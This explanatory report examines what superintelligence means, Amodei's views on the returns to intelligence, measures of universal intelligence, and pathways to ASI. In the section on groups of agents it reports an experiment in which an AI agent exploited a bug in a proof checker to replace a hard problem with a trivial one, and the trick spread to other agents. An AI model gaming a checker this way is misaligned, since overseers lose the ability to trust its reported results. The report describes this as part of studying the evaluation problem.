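Chaos gives the clearest example of diminishing returns. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, the largest tolerable error is Δ, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the forecast stays useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors grow tenfold each day, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only three days. A defender of the strong sense could reply that intelligent people often avoid problems like this. For example, an engineer can build a flood barrier without predicting the weather on any particular day.

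Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are higher in some fields. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new techniques such as gene editing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

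From this Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but is "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. He treats these differently, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one, because he expects a fixed delay. Scientists have to build equipment, run experiments and try again a certain number of times, and even if they did a vast amount of work in parallel, little of it might be finished in the first year.

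Amodei's evidence about biology is also incomplete. He says that having many more talented, creative researchers would speed up discovery, and the history of CRISPR supports this. Adding researchers as good as the best humans would be enough for superintelligence in the limited sense, but his examples don't show how much more a mind far better than any of them would achieve.

In a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology, where at some point "you just have to try things". He accepted that the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but thought the real world "has a lot of limiters". He found talk of using a moon's worth of computation to make an AI god a little sensationalistic.

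Critics of the 2024 essay asked how anyone could be confident that none of these bottlenecks could be overcome by applying many times more thought to a subject than civilisation ever has. A superintelligence might build robots that run experiments around the clock, or machines that manufacture things atom by atom. Amodei partly agrees. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to find ways round many of the obstacles, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. In his view, only the physical laws are absolute. He and his critics therefore disagree more about how soon intelligence will get round the obstacles than about whether it can.

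AI researchers and developers disagree enormously about how much intelligence beyond the human level could achieve. One critic expected that if AI beat the top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Assuming powerful AI of roughly the current kind, an Anthropic employee saw around a 30–40% chance of things like advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture most of a star's energy) within the essay's five to ten years, and guessed that Amodei was somewhat less convinced about Dyson spheres.

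Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. If that is right, expectations for superintelligence are too high even in the limited sense.

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

In April 2026 RobertM argued on LessWrong that Amodei probably does not believe in superintelligence, and that many people's relationship with Anthropic rests on the false belief that he does. By believing in superintelligence, RobertM meant roughly believing that "the returns to intelligence past the human level are large", in the sense that more intelligence would give much more power to steer the world, and that it is practical to build a system with such intelligence.

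The oldest evidence is a conversation from October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part alongside Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Yudkowsky worried about an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of the happiness people want. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei asks whether a visual system as good as the human one, which Google might build in 10 or 20 years, would be safe as a component of a larger AI. Yudkowsky is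 fairly relaxed about the algorithms of the time, but "much more worried" about running them on a moon-sized computer.

These disagreements are mostly about how AI might go wrong and how hard it would be to control. Someone could agree with Amodei on all of them and still expect a superintelligence to transform the world in a week. RobertM picked out one remark as telling but conceded that the conversation as a whole does not strongly support the claim.

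The later evidence is more relevant. At a 2017 conference, Amodei said that people might need to build only AIs that "perform particular engineering tasks", not one that decides how to organise society. RobertM thought some of Amodei's remarks at the conference showed that he had not asked how to reach a safe point and stop there without someone crossing a dangerous threshold. RobertM also cited a 2016 paper on AI safety and the two long essays, and paraphrased several Anthropic employees as confirming that Amodei was less convinced about superintelligence than they were. The employees' account is second-hand, but they are better placed than most people to know his views.

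Commenters objected that a country of geniuses in a data centre plainly is superintelligence. One reviewed definitions by Nick Bostrom and others and found that they all describe something much smarter than people, but none requires it to have any particular effect on the world. On this view, RobertM should have said only that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does. RobertM replied that Amodei's geniuses were not what the post meant by the word, but admitted that its definition did not conclusively rule them out. The post used "superintelligence" to refer to a bundle of beliefs, including the belief that vast differences in intelligence can quickly produce results that look like magic. RobertM offered to use a better term if anyone could think of one.

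Another reply was that Amodei might believe all of this and avoid the word for political reasons. Amodei does write that a "sci-fi" tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously. But RobertM thought that the essay mainly reflects Amodei's real views, and the record since then supports this. *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition of powerful AI to discuss dangers, where Amodei has less reason to play down what AI could do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found that essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work. In June 2026 Amodei was still predicting a country of geniuses, perhaps within a year or two.

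The most useful comment split the disagreement into how intelligent a system can get, how hard the world is to change, and whether those in charge could agree to hold back. The commenter guessed that RobertM and Amodei differ mainly over how hard the world is to change, and to some extent over holding back.

Amodei's own writing fits this guess. On achievable intelligence, he expects AI will probably help build more powerful AI and will "continue to get smarter quickly". His list of limiting factors covers obstacles in the outside world. As for holding back, he told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. He was concerned with systems that improve human society, which can only change so fast "in a human and humane way". A footnote in the 2024 essay similarly suggests that the pace it describes is close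 to what society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

RobertM did not think anyone could coherently believe in superintelligence and also prefer not to use it to reshape society rapidly. This seems too strong, since a government can believe that a weapon would win a war and still choose not to use it. But Amodei's forecast does leave out why such restraint would last. If a system could achieve in a month what he expects to take years, the slower pace would last only as long as everyone who had such a system held back. Someone who believes such a system is possible would therefore expect Amodei to explain what would make everyone hold back, whereas someone who thinks that experiments set the pace has much less to explain. This does not settle whether Amodei wants to build anything beyond his country of geniuses.

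Amodei does believe in superintelligence as it is usually defined, so the headline claim is misleading. The narrower claim, that he expects much less than RobertM does from intelligence far above the human level, is well supported, and Amodei comes close to saying so in the Douthat interview. A similar division may exist among people who work on AI safety. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, suggests that some of them may implicitly have in mind something less than an AI "that is to us as we are to ants".

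### A ten-year project

An invented example shows how much depends on experiments. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six running trials, one after the other. If an AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, and the trials take 1/*r* of the time they used to, the project takes

$$T = \frac{4}{s} + \frac{6}{r} \text{ years}$$

| What changes | Thinking (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
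|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Thinking is ten times faster and trials take half as long | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.94 |
| Thinking is instant and trials take half as long | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed saves less than five months, while halving the trials saves three years. Extra speed alone therefore soon adds little, and the large gains have to come from a mind that needs less experimentation.

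Better thinking could realistically shorten trials. If the six years consist of two three-year rounds, and the first fails because the researchers chose the wrong dose, choosing the right dose at the start halves the time. A more effective drug helps too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. But a large effect doesn't help when it is slow to appear. If someone invented a drug that doubled the human lifespan, confirming this might take decades.

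Even if the AI could think instantly, it would have to cut the trials from six years to one to finish the project ten times faster. Amodei expects about that, since he allows roughly a year from start to finish for a drug that works well. He is therefore already assuming that intelligence can replace a good deal of experiment. A hundredfold speed-up would need trials of about five weeks. In this example, the disagreement between the limited and the strong sense is about whether enough intelligence could shorten the trials from a year to five weeks.

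A whole field can speed up more than any one project in it. If thinking were instant and researchers had the laboratories and patients to start ten such projects together, all ten would finish after six years. The projects would have to be independent, as Amodei thinks many of the big discoveries in biology are. If one project needed the results of another, their six-year trials would have to run in succession and would take twelve years, longer than the period he is forecasting.

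### Evidence that would help

The main disagreement is over how far intelligence can replace experiment. Success in mathematics is a poor test of this because proofs need no laboratory, so both sides would expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to make rapid progress there. AlphaFold is a better test. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle because it did much better than decades of careful modelling by physicists. It can also save a biologist months of laboratory work. However, its developers trained it on a large collection of protein structures that other biologists had worked out by experiment. It shows that AI can replace many experiments after people have done enough of them, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could do without them.

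Software provides a different kind of evidence, because programmers rarely have to wait for anything to grow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of an intelligence explosion, observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to formalise. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. All this suggests that the world changes slowly even where experiments are easy to run. A believer in the strong sense can reply that today's AI is not yet intelligent enough to do the work between tasks, and the software evidence doesn't rule that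 out.

A more direct test would be to give a weaker and a stronger AI the same laboratory, budget and problem, and count how many experiments each needs to solve it. With everything else fixed, this measures the returns to intelligence almost exactly as defined. The results would favour the strong sense if each new generation of AI needed far fewer experiments than the last, with no sign of levelling off, but if the number soon stopped falling, they would favour the limited sense, at least for that kind of problem.

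Historical tests could be cheaper. For example, researchers could train an AI only on what biologists had published by 1990 and see whether it proposes using CRISPR to edit genes. Success would suggest that existing data is enough to make important new discoveries. But keeping later knowledge out of the training data and the questions would be hard, and the test could only cover discoveries that humans eventually made. Clinical trials avoid both problems. If drugs designed by AI begin to succeed in their first trial much more often than other drugs, intelligence is replacing some of the experiments that Amodei expects to limit the pace of progress.

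## The view that superintelligence is not one definite thing

The argument over what a vastly superior mind could achieve assumes that one mind can be vastly superior to another. Some critics think this assumption has no clear meaning. If they are right, superintelligence has no definite meaning either, so researchers and developers cannot share an understanding of what it would entail.

### The argument from many dimensions

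*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, uses a comparison of animals to argue that intelligence varies along many dimensions, and that having more of it "overall" may not mean anything clear. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, yet each species' abilities serve its own purposes well enough. An extra ability is not always an advantage, since it may use up energy or supply more information than the animal has time to sort through.

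Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind has many abilities, and can be strong in some and weak in others.
2. How much an ability is worth depends on what its owner is trying to do, and where.
3. So nobody can say which of two minds is more intelligent overall without first deciding which abilities count, and how much.
4. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people overall, so the word has no definite meaning until someone makes those decisions.

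Human abilities tend to go together. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that the standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing when psychologists apply them correctly, which is why a single number can be informative about a person. This pattern need not hold when we compare people with machines. Feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, but they are trivial for a computer that can do little else.

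*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) doubts that even human intelligence is general. People who call it general may mean that an average educated adult can do many things, or that humans can specialise in almost anything. The paper objects to both claims. Most people are bad at chess, even though Magnus Carlsen excels at it, and many animals do things that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echo.

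One reply to the echo example is that humans invented sonar. Reasoning, learning from others and making tools let people make up for abilities they lack, whereas a bat cannot use its hearing to learn algebra. A defender of the ordinary idea of intelligence can say that the word refers to these abilities and not to the bat's hearing. This answers the comparison with bats well, but it helps less in ranking two minds that reason, learn and make tools in different proportions.

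The point about context is a weaker objection than it might seem. People who want a superintelligence want to use it in the human world, and the draft accepts that a useful one would have to be better than humans at whatever abilities matter for human problems. The draft criticizes enthusiasts for rarely explaining which abilities those are, or how having more of them would end poverty. This criticism is fair, but enthusiasts could answer it by being more specific.

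Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue, and that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". He also thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unworkable because no clear test separates it from current AI. One reader asked why the subjectivity of intelligence mattered when AI was getting better at programming, mathematics and many other things.

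Kaplan's own essay compares machines with people when it says that self-driving vehicles could reduce the toll of road accidents by 80 to 90 percent. That comparison is sensible because we can count crashes without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Doubts about the word "superintelligence" also leave open how much AI will change the world. Genewein and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* for the possibility that AGI will matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. People could accept or reject this forecast whether or not they believe that intelligence has a single scale.

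### A score that covers every task

If ranking minds requires deciding which abilities count and how much, one solution is to choose a set of weights. The Legg-Hutter score, the formal measure on which DeepMind's researchers loosely base their definition of ASI, assigns a weight to every task, or "environment", that a computer could simulate. The total reward in any one environment cannot exceed 1. To calculate an agent's score, the reward it can expect in each environment is multiplied by that environment's weight, and the results are added up. Legg and Hutter call this score the agent's universal intelligence.

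There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, meaning those that a short program can describe. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the intelligent guess for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. The weighting gives higher scores to agents that, on average, make the simpler guess.

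The score is sensible in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it can use simple patterns in a huge range of environments.

The score can't be calculated exactly, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants a practical test, but a quantity can be well defined even if we can only estimate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximate version, and Legg and Hutter had earlier suggested using a measure of simplicity that also counts how long a program takes to run.

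The weights are a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this made little difference, since translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold, and a hundred bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

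The choice of language can affect a ranking. Suppose there are only three tasks and two languages for describing them. Language A describes simple patterns briefly, while language B has a very short command for chess but needs long descriptions for everything else.

| Task | Length in A (bits) | Weight in A | Length in B (bits) | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeating pattern | 2 | 1/4 | 12 | 1/4,096 |
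| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 13 | 1/8,192 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/2 |

A chess specialist earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns half the reward on each of the simple tasks and nothing at chess. Each agent behaves the same way whether it is scored in language A or language B, but their ranking reverses. In language A the generalist scores about 0.19 and the specialist about 0.001, while in language B the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.0002.

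*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter later co-wrote, proves that an unfortunate choice of reference machine can bring the score of AIXI, the agent that the measure is supposed to rank highest, arbitrarily close to the minimum. It also proves that any agent a computer can run scores arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

Requiring a natural reference machine, perhaps one for which other standard machines have short translations, would still leave someone to choose the standard machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that such a requirement only moves the choice elsewhere. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects an earlier step, the use of Occam's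 razor to justify the weights.

Another objection is political. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives universal intelligence as an example of "presuming value-neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. Legg and Hutter could answer that they set out to measure intelligence, not usefulness, and that an agent can be intelligent at tasks nobody cares about. That is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but most people who spend billions of dollars on superintelligence, or campaign to ban it, care which tasks it can do.

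Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. A strict limit would remove many of the mathematical guarantees that make AIXI attractive. It would also require someone to decide what interests humans, the kind of choice that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say researchers should make openly. The Legg-Hutter score therefore shows that a single scale of intelligence is possible, but not that only one scale is reasonable.

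### Better at everything that matters

Some comparisons don't need a scale. In the decathlon, a table converts times and distances into points, and a different table might change the winner of a close contest. But an athlete who beat the world's best specialist in each of the ten events would win under any table that gives more points for better performances.

An AI that outperformed the best humans at every task that matters would be more intelligent than they are no matter how the tasks were weighted, so superintelligence is not meaningless just because intelligence has many dimensions. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* accepts that a mind could in principle excel on every dimension, though it says nobody knows how to build one. This kind of superiority is unusual between similar minds. If two people's levels of ten independent abilities were set at random, the chance that one of them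 would be better at all ten would be only 1 in 512. But developers do not set a system's abilities at random, and they can keep working on its weak points.

Current AI systems have uneven capabilities. Genewein and colleagues list tasks that frontier AI has completed at great expense, including proving a result about the equations of fluid flow and converting a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also report that today's models have clear limitations in learning continually, working with very long inputs and planning robustly. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, so capabilities will probably remain uneven at least until then.

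When neither of two systems is better at everything, their ranking can depend even on how their scores are averaged. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores AI on ten dimensions, such as planning, memory and embodiment, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. Suppose the weights are equal, one system scores 0.9 on nine dimensions and 0.1 on the tenth, and another scores 0.75 on all ten. The uneven system has the higher ordinary average (0.82 to 0.75) but the lower geometric mean (0.72 to 0.75). A pure geometric mean is also zero whenever any one score is zero, so the million desk-bound experts, who have no robots, might get zero for embodiment and therefore zero overall.

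The idea of being better at everything that matters is harder to apply to an AI that is far better than the best specialist in 95 fields out of 100, but worse than an ordinary adult in the other five, all of which depend on remembering what happened last month. This AI might still satisfy Bostrom's definition, which requires it to outperform people only in "virtually all" domains, but that depends on how the domains are counted. Counting each branch of mathematics as a separate domain would raise the share in which the AI does better than people, and dividing up the jobs that need a good memory would lower it.

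Counting only the tasks that matter helps to some extent, since nobody would say a system fell short of superintelligence because it wrote poor limericks. But whether a bad memory matters depends on the job. It may not matter at all for a proof that takes an afternoon, but it could outweigh all the AI's strengths in running a company, because a chief executive who forgets every decision after a month will keep undoing them.

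It also depends on what help is available. If a human assistant could keep good enough notes for the AI, the two together might outperform any existing company. Adding one person would then make an enormous difference, so the AI would fail the definition DeepMind considered and rejected, under which adding people makes practically no difference.

The reply therefore works for a system that is far better than people at everything, but much less well for one that is far better at most things. This is awkward because the uneven systems will probably come first, and people will have to decide what to do about them while the word "superintelligence" is least definite.

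### Contested or just confused?

People may go on disagreeing about such systems however much they learn about them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disagreements of this kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He argued that people endlessly dispute the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy", and that they do so with respectable arguments, although no argument could settle the matter.

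Gallie's main example is a championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own team the true champions. They all mean the same thing by "champions", but they disagree about what playing well consists of.

Gallie considered a concept essentially contested only if using it credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently by importance, and it must be open to changes nobody can predict. People who use the concept must also know that others use it differently, and defend their own use against them. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, warns against taking "essentially contested" to mean "very, very contested", and argues that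 the label is no reason to condemn a concept.

Gallie saw that a dispute could meet all of these conditions and still rest on confusion. The supporters might be talking about two different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, without noticing. He therefore added two more conditions. Everyone who uses the concept must acknowledge the authority of the same original exemplar, such as an admired early team that all later teams try to imitate. It must also be plausible that the rivalry among these users helps to maintain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

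Aguilera Briones (2026) applies this idea to AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, arguing that three prominent definitions measure different things and are "not three estimates of one quantity." One measures how well a system performs and across how broad a range of tasks, another compares its profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult, and a third measures how efficiently it learns new skills.

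The same facts can lead to different answers about whether AI is AGI, depending on the definition. Aguilera Briones illustrated this by using five families of definition to check the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the fifth, based on economic value, was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. Aguilera Briones also chose and scored the definitions without independent checks.

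Aguilera Briones infers that more evidence about what AI can do will not by itself end the disagreement. This seems right for systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, but it is less convincing for a system that is better at everything, since that system would meet most of the definitions.

The paper finds that "intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie described, but leaves open whether people who argue about AGI recognise a shared exemplar. This matters if Evnine (2014) is right, in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, that the exemplar is the key to Gallie's theory. Other interpreters have played it down.

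Superintelligence fits Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts less well than AGI does. The human mind is a plausible exemplar for AGI, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Gallie was fairly lenient about what counts as an exemplar, and for democracy he accepted a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms. The tradition that began with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a weaker candidate, because the democratic tradition includes reforms that people carried out, whereas Good's machine exists only as a description. It is also hard to see Mark Zuckerberg's personal assistant, which helps its user to be a better friend, as an attempt to imitate Good's machine.

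Much of the disagreement about superintelligence therefore looks more like the confusion Gallie wanted to rule out, in which people use one word for several concepts without distinguishing them. A committee could easily settle whether an AI must surpass the best humans or only match them, and whether to count one copy of it or all its copies. The choice would matter to few people unless a law or contract depended on it. A committee could not as easily settle which tasks matter, because people have good reasons to care about different ones. Someone who fears an AI takeover will care about hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, while a hospital will care about diagnosis.

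Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that overlooking such differences creates an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term gives the false impression that everyone has the same goal. Their paper is mainly about AGI, but they say that similar disagreements affect "superintelligence". The million experts clearly met some published definitions and failed others with very similar wording, which supports this claim.

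They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead of a single grand one. The same approach would help people who argue about superintelligence. A developer and a campaigner could each say whether and when they expect an AI to be able to break into any computer network, or to run a drug trial without help. They would then know whether they disagreed about the future, even if they never agreed on which of these systems counted as superintelligent.

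## How it would be built: scaling, new methods, groups of agents or self-improvement

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that people who warn about superintelligence seldom explain how anyone would build it. He compares them to someone who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first showing that anyone can clone one. But developers have published such explanations. The fullest is *From AGI to ASI*, in which Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways: more computing power, new methods, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on several at once, with gains on one helping the others.

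They start from a system at the level of a median human and ask how it could come to outperform large groups of experts. Many researchers who call today's methods a dead end are talking about an earlier step, from present systems to the human level. Someone could believe that language models will never match a person, but that once another kind of system did, more computers would soon make it superintelligent.

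### Scaling

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and letting them use more computing power on each problem. Performance on tests has mostly risen with scale along predictable curves, though some of these trends have not held.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which is the computing power available, adjusted upwards when better algorithms get more out of the same machines. They multiply three annual growth rates:

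- *Better hardware (1.5).* The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. This is perhaps the least uncertain factor.
- *More investment (2.5).* Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- *Better algorithms (3).* Each year, researchers need about a third as much computation to reach a given level of performance. This figure comes from image recognition, and studies of language models found similar or perhaps higher rates. A newer estimate across many tests is about 6.

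$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10 to be conservative, but warn that the uncertainties compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Over a decade, the choice of assumptions makes an enormous difference:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Their rounded estimate | 10 | 10 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
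| Investment stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |

Growth in investment looks the least likely to last. At 2.5 times a year, spending would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, taking an industry that spends $100 billion a year to several times what the world economy now produces. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a given AI task by at least three quarters each year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

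Effective compute measures what goes into AI, and its effect on ability is much less certain. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute would raise ability by one step a year if each equal step needs ten times as much compute as the last, or tenfold a year if ability rises in proportion to compute.

Developers may also run out of good text to train on later this decade. AI can write more, although models trained carelessly on their own output can get worse. A more promising method is to let a model work on each problem for a long time and train its successor on the best answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in roughly this way, by playing against itself. Scaling also needs electricity, chips and sites for data centres, and the largest systems can spend more time moving data than calculating.

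The big developers are all relying on scale to some extent, since they keep buying more computers. But Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods are insufficient even for AGI. Greg Brockman appears to disagree, since he believes that OpenAI has already reached AGI.

### New methods

Researchers who think current methods are missing something disagree about how much. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of current methods from paradigm shifts. An evolution might give a language model a better memory or let it keep learning after release. A paradigm shift would replace the model's basic design or training method. They think some evolutions will be necessary for AGI, and that nobody can usefully forecast a paradigm shift.

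Several well-known researchers think the gap is large. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He thought the main problem was that models generalise far worse than people do. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, and use what they learn to plan. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate people when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions.

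These three proposals differ, but none is an argument against large computers. Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which Genewein and colleagues cite in favour of scaling because it argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually work best. All three men spoke before AI produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Those proofs make it harder to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have written, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can learn a new job over several months.

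The Decoder, a news site, reports that a growing number of researchers see language models as a dead end. Not all of them are sceptical about superintelligence. A safety researcher who shares their doubts about language models replied to Newport that LeCun and Sutton still consider superintelligence plausible, or even likely, within 20 years.

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed a more basic obstacle, called the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner hypothesizes that AI may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts of its own. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way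 to general relativity.

That seems right, but no human could have done it either with only those books and no new observations. The comparison would be fairer if the model could also build telescopes and run experiments. It would then have to wait for results, a limit Dario Amodei also expects in biology. The 2026 proofs don't refute the hypothesis, since a proof can be new without containing a new fundamental concept.

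### Groups of agents

If individual systems stopped improving near the human level, developers could still run more of them. The million experts described earlier in this report would be built this way. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough collection of human-level systems could amount to ASI even if none of them was a genius.

They compare such a group to a research institute, which can solve problems that no single member could. AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. An operator could add members by starting more copies, and the copies could share what they learned almost immediately. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a company might need fewer layers of management. Other groups might have no leader and divide work through prices and auctions.

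But human groups benefit from diversity as well as numbers, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues say that agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and only superficially from specialising. It is still unclear whether groups of near-identical agents can do much better than their members. Amodei's country of geniuses depends heavily on whether they can, and Naam's doubts about a million agents apply to this pathway.

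A group also needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. Adding agents to this group would have increased the number of accepted proofs without solving more of the original problems.

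Developers improve AI by measuring it, but nobody has a good test of general ability far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this general difficulty the evaluation problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are already "getting harder to measure". AI can help write and mark the tests, but someone still has to know whether its marking is reliable.

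### Recursive self-improvement

Several companies now plan to put into practice I. J. Good's idea that machines would design better machines. Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three mechanisms. First, AI can write better code and design better chips for its successors. Second, it can produce data, such as proofs and software tools, that later systems learn from. Third, groups of agents can specialise and use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further.

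Newport calls the argument for self-improvement a rhetorical sleight of hand, because it leaves the machines to work out how to build a superintelligence. This is a fair description of Good's version, and its missing premise, about how much each machine improves on the last, can be put as a question about time. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

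$$T_n = \frac{1 - f^{\,n}}{1 - f} \text{ years}$$

or simply *n* years if *f* is exactly 1. Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand.

| Time for each doubling | Ten doublings take | What happens if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the one before | 4.5 years | Ability becomes infinite within five years |
| The same as the one before | 10 years | Growth is steady and exponential |
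| 110% of the one before | 16 years | Growth keeps slowing down |

The first row is an example of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises until the formula gives an infinite answer. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth would have to level off at some point, but Genewein and colleagues don't know where. All three rows involve AI improving AI, so a company can show that it has started this process without showing that an explosion will follow.

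OpenAI has the most specific public target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of human labour.

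In November the company published estimates of how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

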